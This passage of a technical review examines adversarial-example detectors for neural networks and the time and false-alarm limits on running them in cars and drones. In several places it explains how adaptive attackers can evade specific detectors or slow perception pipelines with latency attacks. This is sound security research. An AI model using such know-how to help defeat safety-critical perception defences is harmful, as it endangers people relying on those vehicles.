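The adaptive test had missed this weakness because it changed only the LID term and kept the attack's usual low confidence, which required an image just past the boundary and no further. It was a mistake to treat the failed search as evidence that no image could evade detection. Ma and colleagues were open about using default attack settings and leaving attack confidence to future work, and they presented LID mainly as a way to study adversarial regions.

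### How detection falls as confidence rises

The detector might still have needed only better training examples. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested this by varying κ, the confidence parameter of the Carlini–Wagner attack. The attack continues until the score of the wrong class exceeds that of every other class by at least κ. Lu and colleagues used the networks released by Ma and colleagues and, for the main results, trained each detector on the same attack and confidence it would be tested on.

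| Confidence κ | CIFAR-10: AUC | CIFAR-10: attacks flagged | CIFAR-10: flagged after training on all five levels | MNIST: attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 89.2% | 44.6% | 58.6% |
| 10 | 0.94 | 65.4% | 43.1% | 53.8% |
| 20 | 0.83 | 43.2% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 0.83 | 43.3% | 43.7% | 31.5% |
| 40 | 0.83 | 40.4% | 41.7% | 48.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the AUC at κ = 0 agrees with the original result. On MNIST it was 0.89, well below the 0.99 that Ma and colleagues had reported for the same kind of attack. Performance fell quickly as κ increased on both datasets, even though the detector had been trained on examples of the same attack. Training on all five confidence levels together reduced performance at low confidence and changed little at high confidence. Lu and colleagues don't give the false positive rates for these detection rates, so the AUC is safer to rely on.

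Another attack, the elastic-net attack (EAD), often evaded the detector even at low confidence. EAD also penalises the l1 norm of the change, which favours changing fewer pixels. At κ = 0, the detector flagged 42.9% or 64.7% of EAD's CIFAR-10 examples, depending on the rule for choosing the final image.

They also tested the detector on adversarial examples transferred from another network. As before, it had been trained on examples from the same attack at the same confidence, but those examples were made on the defended network. On MNIST, with EAD at κ = 40, the detector flagged 31.3% of the transferred images. Only 0.8% were unflagged and classified correctly, so about 68% both fooled the classifier and escaped detection. The CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence about security, because the classifier still labelled most of the transferred images correctly.

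The make-up of a minibatch may explain why confidence matters, although neither team suggests this. A random minibatch of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains about ten from each class, so the 20 nearest neighbours of any image normally include at least two classes. In the last layers, a normal image lies close to its own class and far from the others. If ten of its neighbours are at distance 1 and ten at distance 10, its LID estimate is 0.9. An adversarial image that has only just crossed the boundary lies between two classes. It might have ten neighbours at distance 6 and ten at distance 10, which gives an estimate of 3.9. If the attack continues, the image moves in close to the wrong class and its estimate falls back to 0.9.

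On this reading, a high LID mostly shows that an input lies between classes, and has little to do with the dimension of an adversarial subspace. That fits another result from Ma and colleagues. In the CIFAR-10 network, LID began to separate adversarial images from the rest only in the fully connected layers near the end, most strongly in the final layer.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because BIM-b also goes well past the boundary, yet the detector recognised it almost perfectly. Taking 50 steps may carry an image beyond the normal examples of the wrong class, where its neighbours again look unusual. Athalye and colleagues asked whether a large LID is a fundamental property of adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks. The dependence on κ strongly suggests that it is a by-product.

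### Four other geometric measures

**Kernel density** measures how crowded the activations are around an input. For an input with activations z and n stored normal inputs with activations zⱼ, it is

(1/n) · Σ exp(−‖z − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

or the same formula with a different constant. Each stored input contributes a number close to 1 if it is near and close to 0 if it is far, and the bandwidth σ determines what counts as near. A low density is suspicious. The choice of bandwidth is delicate, and in the tests by Ma and colleagues the best value ranged from 0.26 on CIFAR-10 to 3.79 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the AUC was 0.91 for the Carlini–Wagner attack but only 0.65 for FGM.

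Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which an adaptive attack made kernel density detection substantially harder by adding density to the attacker's objective. Density changes smoothly as the activations move, so an attacker can follow its gradient without the jumps that blocked the attack on LID.

**Mahalanobis distance** takes into account that activations vary more in some directions than in others. With the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of normal activations, it is

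√( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

If normal activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, a shift of 5 is a distance of 0.5 standard deviations along the first axis and 5 along the second. A small shift can therefore make an input stand out if normal activations vary little in that direction. The usual detector computes the distance to each class at each layer, keeps the smallest, and combines the layers' scores with a logistic regression trained on normal and adversarial inputs.

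Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2022), in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, tested the LID and Mahalanobis distance detectors without adversarial examples to train on. They replaced the logistic regression with a one-class classifier, which learns only from the scores of clean inputs. With a few hundred clean CIFAR-10 images, both detectors performed close to chance. With ten times as many, the Mahalanobis detector reached AUCs between 0.83 and 0.90 on gradient-based attacks, while LID stayed between 0.49 and 0.58. Much of the LID detector's success seems to depend on knowing the attack. None of the attacks tested was designed to evade either detector.

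Drenkow and colleagues propose **random-subspace consistency** as an alternative. They average the activations of each class in the layer before the output to get one prototype per class. For a new input, they project its 512 activations onto eight different random subspaces of 16 dimensions and find the nearest prototype in each. If too few of the eight prototypes belong to the same class, they treat the input as suspicious.

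The method relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which random projections approximately preserve distances if they keep enough dimensions. An input that is clearly closest to one prototype should therefore stay closest to it in nearly every subspace. An input that lies between two prototypes will switch between them from one subspace to another.

The AUCs were between 0.92 and 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, across three networks and six kinds of attack. They depended on the number of subspaces. For PGD on a ResNet-18, the AUC rose from 0.77 with two subspaces to 0.98 with 32. The AUCs were lower on mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, where they were between 0.74 and 0.79 for gradient-based attacks even with 32 subspaces. They were also lower for attacks that aimed at a particular wrong class on CIFAR-10, at between 0.86 and 0.89 for every attack except FGSM, which had an AUC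 of about 0.52.

The attacker in these tests knew the classifier's weights but did not try to fool the detector. Drenkow and colleagues argue that the vote among subspaces adds robustness because it has no gradient. Athalye and colleagues had already beaten several defences that lacked a gradient by using a smooth approximation to supply one. An attacker might not need an approximation here, because an input whose activations lie close to the prototype of the wrong class should win all eight votes, and the network's ordinary gradient shows how to move towards that prototype. Drenkow and colleagues also suggest that an attacker might evade detection by spreading the change more evenly over the features, but they leave this to future work.

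A defence can use a **learned clean-signal subspace** to remove suspicious parts of the activations instead of flagging the input. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *Subspace Defense* for language models such as BERT that classify sentences, where an attacker swaps words instead of changing pixels. They found that the features of clean sentences varied mostly along a few directions, as did the changes that attacks caused. The features of attacked sentences, which are the sum of the two, varied along more directions than either. This suggests that the clean features and the changes mostly use different directions.

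A projection onto the p leading clean directions, which form the columns of a matrix Vₚ, should then keep the meaning and discard much of the attack:

ĥ = Vₚ Vₚᵀ h

On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, accuracy stayed high even for small p, and accuracy under attack improved. The full method learns the projection as two extra linear layers. One part of the training loss rewards accurate reconstruction of the features, and another penalises statistical dependence between what the filter keeps and what it discards.

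The attack in this analysis was TextFooler, a general word-swapping attack that does not target the filter. An attacker who knows the subspace could instead look for word changes that act within it, because the projection leaves those changes untouched. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the projection reduces the effect of adversarial examples but does not eliminate it.

### What the comparisons cost

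All these methods reuse activations that the classifier computes anyway, so the only extra computation is the comparison. The table counts the main multiplications for one input at a layer with 512 activations, assuming the defender has stored everything that does not depend on the input.

| Method | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Projection onto a clean subspace of 16 dimensions | about 16,000 |
| LID with a minibatch of 100 | about 51,000 |
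| Eight random subspaces of 16 dimensions, ten classes | about 67,000 |
| Mahalanobis distance, ten classes sharing one covariance matrix | about 268,000 |
| Kernel density or LID with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images | about 25.6 million |

Neighbour search takes more computation when the defender uses many stored images or many layers. A convolutional layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 values has 65,536 activations, 128 times as many as the layer in the table. Comparing them with those of 100 stored images takes 6.6 million multiplications. A full covariance matrix for that layer would have 4.3 billion entries, so a Mahalanobis detector has to compress the activations first.

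Ma and colleagues used minibatches of 100 to avoid searching the whole training set, but this makes the estimate noisier. Even for data that follow the power law exactly, the standard error with 20 neighbours is about 22% of the LID. A minibatch of 1,000 improved detection but takes ten times as many comparisons.

Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2022), in *FADER*, describe the same problem in detectors that use support vector machines. Such a detector compares each input with a set of training examples, called support vectors, at every layer it monitors. Their number grows in proportion to the training set, and the defender has to keep them all in memory. FADER replaces them with a fixed number of prototypes and adjusts their positions during training. This reduced the number of comparisons by a factor of up to 73 on MNIST, 50 on CIFAR-10 and 82 on a ten-class version of ImageNet. Crecchi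 and colleagues report that the faster detector loses no accuracy and stays robust against an adaptive attack they designed for it. The reduction factors are based on the number of prototypes, so the time saved per frame may be smaller.

### LID detectors since 2025

Researchers still build on LID, often for models developed after 2018. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) combines LID with a measure of curvature to detect adversarial prompts to language models. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) tracks LID through the layers of WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, and compares adversarial changes with harmless ones at the same signal-to-noise ratio. *GradID* (2025) measures the intrinsic dimension of the network's gradients instead of its activations, and its hypothesis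 is that this dimension is lower for adversarial inputs.

LID is also a baseline for newer methods. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) compares its detector with LID and Mahalanobis distance. The detector matches or beats both in simple settings, such as FGSM and BIM attacks on CIFAR-10, but needs further work in harder ones.

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative recent test. It applied LID, average distance to the nearest neighbours, kernel density and Mahalanobis distance to models such as CLIP, which represent pictures and text in a common space. The attacks changed each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels over ten steps, and some also changed a word of the text.

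The results were often close to perfect against attackers who ignored the detector. On a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50, LID had AUCs of at least 0.99 on all five classification datasets. The main exception was ALBEF, a model that merges picture and text in extra layers. When the attack targeted this merged representation on ImageNet, the AUC was 0.79 for LID, 0.81 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.52 for neighbour distance.

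Hasanebrahimi and colleagues then let the attacker lower the LID or the neighbour distance while attacking. The table shows the AUCs for the two CLIP models when the attack changed only the picture. The task was to match pictures with captions from the Flickr30k and COCO collections.

| Image encoder and dataset | LID, ordinary attack | LID, adaptive attack | Neighbour distance, ordinary attack | Neighbour distance, adaptive attack |
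|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Flickr30k | 0.985 | 0.838 | 1.000 | 0.678 |
| ResNet-50, COCO | 0.995 | 0.931 | 1.000 | 0.745 |
| Vision transformer, Flickr30k | 0.994 | 0.316 | 1.000 | 0.612 |
| Vision transformer, COCO | 1.000 | 0.838 | 1.000 | 0.684 |

The table does not support Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' conclusion that the method remains robust and reliably separates adversarial from clean inputs. An AUC of 0.316 means the detector usually scored the clean picture as more suspicious than the adversarial one. Neighbour distance did better than LID against ordinary attacks, but its AUC fell below 0.75 in every adaptive test, including those on ALBEF and a similar model, TCL.

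The attacker was also at a disadvantage because the attack computed LID from 20 neighbours in one batch of clean pictures, while the detector used 100 neighbours in another batch. Some results suggest that the attack's search was weak as well. When the attack targeted ALBEF's merged representation on Flickr30k, the LID detector's AUC rose from 0.743 for the ordinary attack to 0.898 for the adaptive one. Part of the rise may come from a change in batch size between the two tests, but an informed attacker could have used the ordinary attack instead. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tried a stronger attack that alternates between fooling the model and fooling the detector, and they call the method robust to that too.

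Their theory has a similar gap. They prove that an adversarial input is, on average, further than a clean one from a randomly chosen clean input. The proof assumes that every clean input lies within some distance α of the manifold and every adversarial input lies more than 3α away. This may hold if the attacker ignores the detector, but an attacker trying to lower the score will look for adversarial inputs closer to the manifold.

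## How much delay and how many false alarms can a car or a drone tolerate?

Researchers mostly test geometric detectors such as LID on stored images, where a slow answer or a false alarm does no harm. A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds. A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) moves one metre in that time, so every delay lengthens the distance it travels before reacting. The camera also delivers 108,000 frames an hour, so even a low false positive rate produces many alarms.

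### From camera to control

A driving system processes each frame in stages. A preprocessing program converts the camera's data to the right format, and a neural network called an object detector finds vehicles and pedestrians. A tracker matches them with objects in earlier frames, a planner chooses a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking commands. Meanwhile, a localization program works out where the car is.

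He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, timed these stages on a full-size self-driving car running Autoware.Universe, which is open-source driving software. Perception in the table covers object detection and tracking. The times exclude capturing the sensor data and moving the steering and brakes.

| Stage | Mean time | Part spent passing data between programs |
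|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | 91 ms | 76 ms |
| Localization | 31 ms | 12 ms |
| Perception | 281 ms | 169 ms |
| Planning | 119 ms | 112 ms |
| Total | 522 ms | 369 ms |

At 30 m/s, a car travels almost 16 metres in 522 ms. He and Shi estimate that a faster way of sharing data between programs would reduce the total delay to 290 ms. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) describes a miniature car on which communication also accounts for most of the delay. The median time from image capture to motor signal was 59.5 ms, of which the neural network took 2.5 ms.

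In a system this slow, a defence that takes 8 ms adds only 24 centimetres to the reaction distance at 30 m/s. The tighter limit is usually how much computing the vehicle can do between frames.

Drones have less computing power to spare, because the computer and the motors share a battery. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) timed object detection and tracking on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer for robots and vehicles. With a simple tracker, ByteTrack, 99% of frames took no more than about 6 ms using a small object detector, YOLOv10-n, and 19 ms using a larger one, RT-DETR-l. These times come from runs under a very weak attack, which slowed the system by at most 2%, and they exclude preparing the image and decoding the network's output. The computer ran in its maximum-power mode, so a drone that limits power to extend its flight would probably be slower.

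### Deadlines, averages and batches

A deadline is the latest time at which a result is still useful. In their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) define slack as the deadline minus the time at which the computation finishes, so negative slack means a missed deadline. They point out that no single deadline applies to every self-driving car, because the acceptable delay depends on speed, sensor rate, braking distance and the design of the control system.

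A driving system that computes too slowly can miss whole frames. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) studied Autoware and another driving system, Apollo. Both process only the newest message and drop any others that arrived while they were busy. On a desktop graphics card, Apollo's object detection averaged 8 ms for a camera image but 116 ms for a scan from the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. When scans arrived at 20 per second, twice the default rate, Apollo dropped 52.7% of them.

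Average latency doesn't show how long the slowest frames take. On He and Shi's car, 1% of results took longer than 1,037 ms. The slowest took 1,418 ms, and a car at 30 m/s travels more than 42 metres in that time. This was the longest time measured in five ten-minute runs. A true worst case is a limit proven to hold for every input. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reviews methods for controlling these times and concludes that no combination of them can yet fully guarantee the safety of a whole driving system.

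Better scheduling can shorten the longest delays. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) describes a test on a simulated version of Autoware with a 100 ms deadline. Changing the order in which the programs ran kept the longest observed latency below 25 ms, 63% less than with the default scheduler.

In *Efficient Autonomous Navigation of a Quadruped Robot in Underground Mines* (2026), localization usually took 100 ms but occasionally took 1.1 seconds. This did not delay the robot's movements, because localization ran in parallel with control. A detector of adversarial inputs could also run in parallel, provided that its warning arrives in time.

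Jitter is the variation in timing from one frame to the next. A controller can compensate for a constant delay by predicting ahead, but an unpredictable delay is harder to correct. The race-car software in *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) kept one high-frequency chain of messages within 0.57 ms of its intended interval. A defence in that chain whose running time varied by several milliseconds would add far more jitter than that.

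A vehicle has to process each frame as it arrives, so the relevant figure is the time for a batch of one. Throughput on large batches is a poor guide to that time. Suppose a graphics card checks 64 images together in 160 ms. That is 400 images a second, or 2.5 ms per image, but no result is available until the full 160 ms have passed. A camera at 30 frames a second would also need about two seconds to supply the 64 images.

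### What fits into 33 milliseconds

If the perception model takes 25 ms of each 33 ms interval between frames, a defence on the same processor has 8 ms left, which is too little to run the perception model a second time. If the defence took 15 ms, each frame would need 40 ms, so the system would process 25 frames a second and drop one in six.

Other vehicles have more time for a defence. In *Beyond Planning* (2026), perception takes about 16 ms of a 50 ms cycle, so a defence could use more than 30 ms. The paper's driving tests also suggest that some systems tolerate missing frames well. When perception ran only five times a second, driving performance collapsed if the car held each command until the next result, but hardly changed if a fast controller kept adjusting the commands in between.

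A defence on a separate processor has more time. It must still complete one frame every 33 ms to keep up, but its result only has to arrive before the car acts on that frame. On He and Shi's car, planning took another 119 ms after perception. A detector could use much of that time without delaying the car's response, provided that the controller can still reject the plan. The detector would have less time on a car with faster communication, because 112 of those 119 ms were spent passing data between programs.

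### A thousand false alarms an hour

A detector with a 1% false positive rate flags 1,080 of the 108,000 harmless frames in an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds. A car that braked at every flag would be unusable. To limit false alarms to one every 1,000 hours, a detector that judges each frame separately would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 108 million.

Alarms are less informative when attacks are rare. If a car meets one real attack in 1,000 hours and its detector raises one false alarm every ten hours, 99% of the alarms are false. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how the car responds, since an alarm that only starts an extra check can occur far more often than one that makes the car brake hard.

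A detector can reduce false alarms by waiting for three flagged frames in a row. If frames were independent, three harmless frames in a row would all be flagged with probability 0.01³, or one in a million, which would give about 0.1 false alarms an hour. Waiting for the two extra frames delays the alarm by 67 ms, during which the car travels two metres.

The rule also makes real attacks harder to catch. If a detector has an independent 90% chance of flagging each adversarial frame, it flags all of the first three frames of an attack only 73% of the time. If the attack continues, the alarm comes after 3.7 frames on average. For a detector that flags only half of the adversarial frames, the average is 14 frames, or almost half a second.

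### Evidence from frames that look alike

Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a reflection or an unusual truck that triggers the detector in one frame will probably trigger it in the next. Suppose the overall false positive rate is still 1%, but a harmless frame that follows a false alarm has a 90% chance of causing another. The 1,080 frames flagged each hour then form 108 runs with an average length of ten frames, and 81% of these runs last at least three frames. Waiting for three flags in a row would therefore leave about 87 false alarms an hour, instead of the 0.1 expected if frames were independent.

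Sequential tests add up evidence and raise the alarm as soon as there is enough, instead of waiting for a fixed pattern. A standard one, CUSUM, updates a score S after each frame t:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(pₜ/qₜ))

Here pₜ is the probability of the detector's latest output during an attack, and qₜ is the probability of that same output during harmless driving. The test raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. If frames are independent, the average gap between false alarms is at least eʰ frames.

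For a detector that flags 90% of adversarial frames and 1% of harmless ones, each flag adds ln(0.9/0.01) = 4.5 to the score, and each unflagged frame adds ln(0.1/0.99) = −2.3. With a threshold of 13.4, three flags in a row still raise the alarm, and false alarms are at least six hours apart on average. But one missed frame no longer resets the count. If the detector flags two frames, misses one and then flags the following frames, the score reaches 15.7 at the fifth frame, whereas the three-in-a-row rule would raise the alarm only at the sixth.

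CUSUM does not correct for similar frames unless qₜ takes the earlier frames into account. In the example with runs of false alarms, a harmless frame after a false alarm has a 90% chance of raising another flag, the same as a frame under attack. The ratio pₜ/qₜ is therefore 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a repeated flag adds nothing to the score. Waiting longer helps only if later frames add new information, for example by showing the object from another angle. The defender has to estimate qₜ from continuous recordings of ordinary driving, because shuffled test images do not show how often false alarms repeat.

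An attacker who knows the rule could leave some frames unaltered to keep the score low. The tracker limits this tactic because it smooths over brief errors by the object detector. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, an attack on the object detector alone may need a success rate above 98% to change the tracker's output. The defender can examine many frames during such a sustained attack, though an attack on the tracker itself may not have to last as long.

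### Attacks under a time limit

An attacker who alters frames between the camera and the network also has a deadline. Running PGD on each frame takes time, while adding a universal perturbation takes almost none but fools the network less reliably. ROOM, the attack by Guesmi and colleagues, combines the two. In advance, the attacker takes a set of images from one class and computes a perturbation for each that pushes it towards the same wrong class. The attacker keeps the perturbation that correlates most strongly with the others, and PGD starts from it when a new frame arrives.

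On CIFAR-10, the ROOM attack processed 200 images a second at a 60% success rate, while ordinary PGD could process only 1.4 a second at that success rate. On ImageNet, ROOM processed 16 images a second and PGD 0.625. At 16 images a second, each image takes 62.5 ms, which is too slow for a camera that records 30 frames a second. However, these tests ran on a Tesla K80, a graphics card from 2014, so the attack would probably run much faster on current hardware.

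The prepared pattern helps most when the attacker has time for only a few steps. After one step on CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy was 49% when PGD started from the pattern and 62% when it started from random noise. After 20 steps, it was zero in both cases. The attacker needs full knowledge of the model, access to the digital images and a pattern that matches the class in view. An attacker with all three may well be fast enough, so a short frame interval is a weak defence.

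### Attacks that make perception late

A latency attack is meant to delay a system's answer, whether or not the answer is also wrong. Gu and colleagues, in their survey, identify a mechanism behind many such attacks that they call intermediate-work amplification. The attacker changes an input so that one stage of the system passes on far more items than usual, and a later stage has to process them all.

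Older object detectors are easy to slow down. They propose many overlapping boxes for each object, then compare the boxes with one another to remove duplicates. The number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of boxes, so an attacker can slow this step by making the detector propose thousands of false boxes. Newer detectors, including YOLOv10 and RT-DETR, do not need this step.

Gu and colleagues' TrackFlood attack adds the same perturbation to every frame. It shifts the extra work to the tracker, which compares every newly detected object with every object it is already following. Phantom objects add to this work immediately, and some stay in the tracker's memory and slow later frames too. The table gives the time within which 99% of frames finished on the Jetson computer and the share of frames that missed a 33 ms deadline. The tested version of BOT-SORT also corrects for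 camera movement.

| Object detector and tracker | Budget of 4 brightness levels | 8 levels | 32 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10-n, ByteTrack | 6 ms, 0% missed | 10 ms, 0% missed | 40 ms, 62% missed |
| YOLOv10-n, OC-SORT | 12 ms, 0% missed | 26 ms, 0% missed | 109 ms, 100% missed |
| RT-DETR-l, ByteTrack | 19 ms, 0% missed | 21 ms, 0% missed | 38 ms, 26% missed |
| YOLOv10-n, BOT-SORT | 40 ms, 7% missed | 43 ms, 12% missed | 103 ms, 100% missed |

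At 8 levels, a standard limit for changes that people hardly notice, the attack was mostly harmless. The processing times per frame do not include the time a defence would take. If an adversarial-input detector added 10 ms to each frame, the slowest 1% of frames with OC-SORT would take at least 36 ms and miss the deadline.

Claims of much larger slowdowns need caution. The survey describes EVADE, an independent test of four attacks that target the step where a detector removes duplicate boxes. EVADE found that the attacks did not transfer between versions of the YOLO object detector and could not use up a time budget of 100 to 500 ms when a graphics card removed the duplicates. This is good evidence against those four attacks at that budget, but a defence with only 8 ms to spare could miss its deadline after a much smaller slowdown.

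If a system has several later stages, the attacker can choose which one gets the extra work. Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AESOP*, attacked a traffic-monitoring system that sends detected people to one network and detected cars to a licence-plate reader. Phantom people raised the time per frame from 45 ms to 13.7 seconds. Phantom cars required almost three times as much computation as phantom people but took only 3.9 seconds, because the graphics card handled the plate reading more efficiently.

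Those networks had untrained weights, so the times do not predict how long a real system would take. In a version with trained networks, the attack reduced the speed from 0.578 to 0.006 images a second, though even the original speed was far too slow for driving. Limiting the queues between stages restored the speed, but only by discarding 96.7% of the detected objects.

### Why a defence with a variable running time becomes a target

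Many systems save time by doing less work on easy inputs. *DyRoNet* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), for example, chooses between several perception models according to how much the picture has changed since the last frame. A defence could do something similar. Suppose every frame gets a quick test that takes 1 ms, and the most suspicious 5% also get a thorough test that takes 40 ms. The average time per frame is 3 ms, which seems to fit easily into the 8 ms available.

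An attacker can increase the defence's delay to 41 ms per frame by making every frame look suspicious. Perception takes another 25 ms, so each frame takes 66 ms and the system processes only about half of the frames. The attacker only has to trigger the quick test, and doesn't have to fool the classifier or evade the detector. Even without an attack, every frame that needs the thorough test would miss its deadline.

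DeepSloth, an attack covered in the survey, exploits networks that stop computing early on easy images. In one test, the first part of such a network ran on a small device and passed difficult images to a remote server. The attack made the device send at least 96% of images to the server.

Capping a system's work limits its running time, but may let an attacker influence what the system ignores. In the TrackFlood tests, Gu and colleagues limited the number of objects that could reach the tracker. With RT-DETR-l, a cap of ten reduced the attack's slowdown from 8% to 1%, but kept only 42% of the objects detected in clean frames. The team warns that an attacker who knew the cap could make the system drop real objects by giving phantom ones higher confidence. An attacker could likewise use up a thorough test's capacity with decoys, then send the real attack.

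A detector that does the same calculations for every input avoids this weakness. For example, if LID uses a fixed set of 100 stored images, an attacker cannot increase the number of comparisons by changing the input.

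## How can detection fit within the time of one frame?

A few milliseconds per frame is too little time to run a second large network, so fast detectors get most of their information from work the vehicle does anyway. They can read activations the classifier has already computed, share its layers or its chip, measure the electricity it uses, or compare its output with an object's movement over earlier frames.

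### Reading the classifier's own activations

A universal perturbation has to change the label of many different pictures. Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Detection of Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, reasoned that it must therefore produce unusually strong activations in the hidden layers. Their detector, HyperNeuron, looks for them in three steps:

1. In advance, it passes 50,000 clean images through the classifier. For each channel of a chosen layer, it averages the activations over the whole image, then records the mean and standard deviation of this average across all the images.
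2. It computes the same averages for a new image and expresses each as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the clean mean. A channel that normally averages 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1, has a z-score of 5 if it rises to 0.9.
3. It averages the highest z-scores and flags the image if the result passes a threshold.

In the layer that the team chose for detecting perturbations covering the whole image, averaging reduces about 200,000 activations to 1,024 numbers, which leaves much less to compare. Patches were easier to detect near the end of the network, where they caused an unusually large spread of activations within a channel. The full detector runs both tests and flags an image if either is positive.

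The main tests used a ResNet50 and ImageNet photographs. The detector cut the share of altered images that fooled the classifier undetected from 80% to 14% for whole-image perturbations and from 89% to 11% for patches. For one large patch, it caught 94.9% of attacks with a false positive rate of 5.02%. At 30 frames per second, that is about three false alarms every two seconds, so a flag could at most trigger a further check.

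Co and colleagues report that their detector adds 0.86 ms per image, but this is an average over a batch of 64. They ran the classifier on a desktop graphics card and the detector on the computer's main processor. A batch took 76 ms without the detector and 131 ms with it, and dividing the extra 55 ms by 64 gives 0.86 ms. Some costs, such as starting each transfer from the graphics card to the processor, do not shrink with the batch, so the detector probably adds between 0.86 and 55 ms to a single frame. That range is too wide to show that the detector fits into 8 ms.

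The team also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and penalises channel averages that rise above their clean values. On average, this attack achieved 53% of the success rate that ordinary perturbations had against an unprotected network. The detector still helped, because the attacker had to use a weaker perturbation to avoid detection. This test covered only whole-image perturbations and only the detector's first layer. HyperNeuron is also designed to detect universal patterns, so its results may not extend to attacks such as Guesmi and colleagues', which adjusts a prepared pattern to each frame.

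Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues (2018), in *The Taboo Trap*, change the classifier so that it needs even less checking. They record the largest activation each training image produces in each layer, and set the layer's limit at a chosen percentile of these values. They then train the network further, penalising activations above the limits. In use, any activation above its layer's limit flags the input.

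The check compares numbers and needs no multiplications. By the paper's count, LeNet5, a small network for recognising digits, uses 961,000 multiplications. Among existing detectors, MagNet adds 20% to that number and SafetyNet adds more than 2,000%. Comparisons still take some time, and the paper gives no figure in milliseconds, but the delay should be small on most hardware.

The detector needs little computation, but it detects careful attacks poorly. The table shows the share of successful attacks that it flagged, with a false positive rate below 1%. DeepFool, the last attack in the table, searches for the smallest change to the input that crosses the decision boundary.

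| Attack | LeNet5, MNIST | M-CifarNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 0.02 | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| FGSM, budget 0.1 | 88% | 64% | 92% |
| PGD, budget 0.07 | 63% | 79% | 94% |
| DeepFool, five steps | 14% | 3% | 5% |

The detector mostly catches attacks that push activations far outside their usual range, which DeepFool avoids by stopping just past the boundary. LID, by contrast, often misses attacks that continue well past the boundary.

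Shumailov and colleagues accept that iterative attacks can break their defence, which they designed to stop attacks that need little computation on low-cost devices. They propose using the limits as a secret key that a manufacturer can vary between products. Depending on the limits, the detection rate for one PGD attack ranged from 61% to 94%. But they did not test the defence against an attacker who tries to discover the limits, or one who knows them and adds a penalty for exceeding them.

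### Sharing layers and chips

Many detectors are slow because they run the classifier more than once. Feature squeezing, for example, compares the classifier's output for the original image with its outputs for simplified copies, such as ones with fewer colours. A large difference suggests that the image is adversarial. If one run takes 25 ms, three runs take 75 ms, which is more than two frame intervals.

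*GERALT* (Chen and Ray, 2023) reduces this work by letting the detector and the classifier share layers. Three small networks process the versions of the image, and the classifier starts from their intermediate results instead of running its own early layers. This requires the networks to be compatible. Simply resizing the intermediate results lowered accuracy on traffic signs from 93.6% to at most 76.6%, but changing the structure of the small network instead raised it to 94.7% in the best combination.

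The system runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. It ran more than three times as fast as standard designs and detected 94.8% of DeepFool attacks. The paper gives no time in milliseconds, no false positive rate and no test against an attacker who knows about the detector. Such a test matters because the detector and the classifier share layers, so a change that misleads those layers affects both.

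Special hardware can also run the detector and the classifier at the same time. *Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) mentions a design by Wang and colleagues that divides one chip's computing units between the two networks. The detector then doesn't have to wait for the classifier to finish, but the classifier has fewer units.

Ptolemy replaces the detection network with a record of which units led to the classifier's answer. It starts from the unit for the predicted class and finds the smallest set of inputs that together contribute at least a chosen share of that unit's value, such as 60%. If the unit's value is 0.46 and its two largest inputs together contribute 0.30, those two are enough because they supply 65% of the value. Ptolemy repeats this for each selected unit, layer by layer, back to the start of the network. The selected units form the image's activation path.

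The defender computes the paths of correctly classified training images in advance and merges them into one path per class. These class paths grow little after about 100 images. The paths of two different classes were on average 36% similar in a test of AlexNet on ten ImageNet classes. A new image is suspicious if its path has too little in common with the path of its predicted class. A small decision program checks this in microseconds.

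Finding the path is the slowest part of detection. In software, it took 15 times as long as running AlexNet and 51 times as long as running ResNet50. Gan and colleagues therefore designed a chip with extra circuits for the task, which add 5.2% to its area, and tried faster ways of choosing units. Using a fixed threshold avoids sorting the contributions. Working forwards through the network allows the chip to select units in one layer while it computes the next. The table gives the total time for classification and detection, with classification alone equal to 1.

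| How Ptolemy selects units | AlexNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards, by sorting contributions | 12.3 | 195.4 |
| Backwards, sorting only in the second half of the network | 1.7 | 47.3 |
| Backwards, with a fixed threshold | 1.2 | 3.2 |
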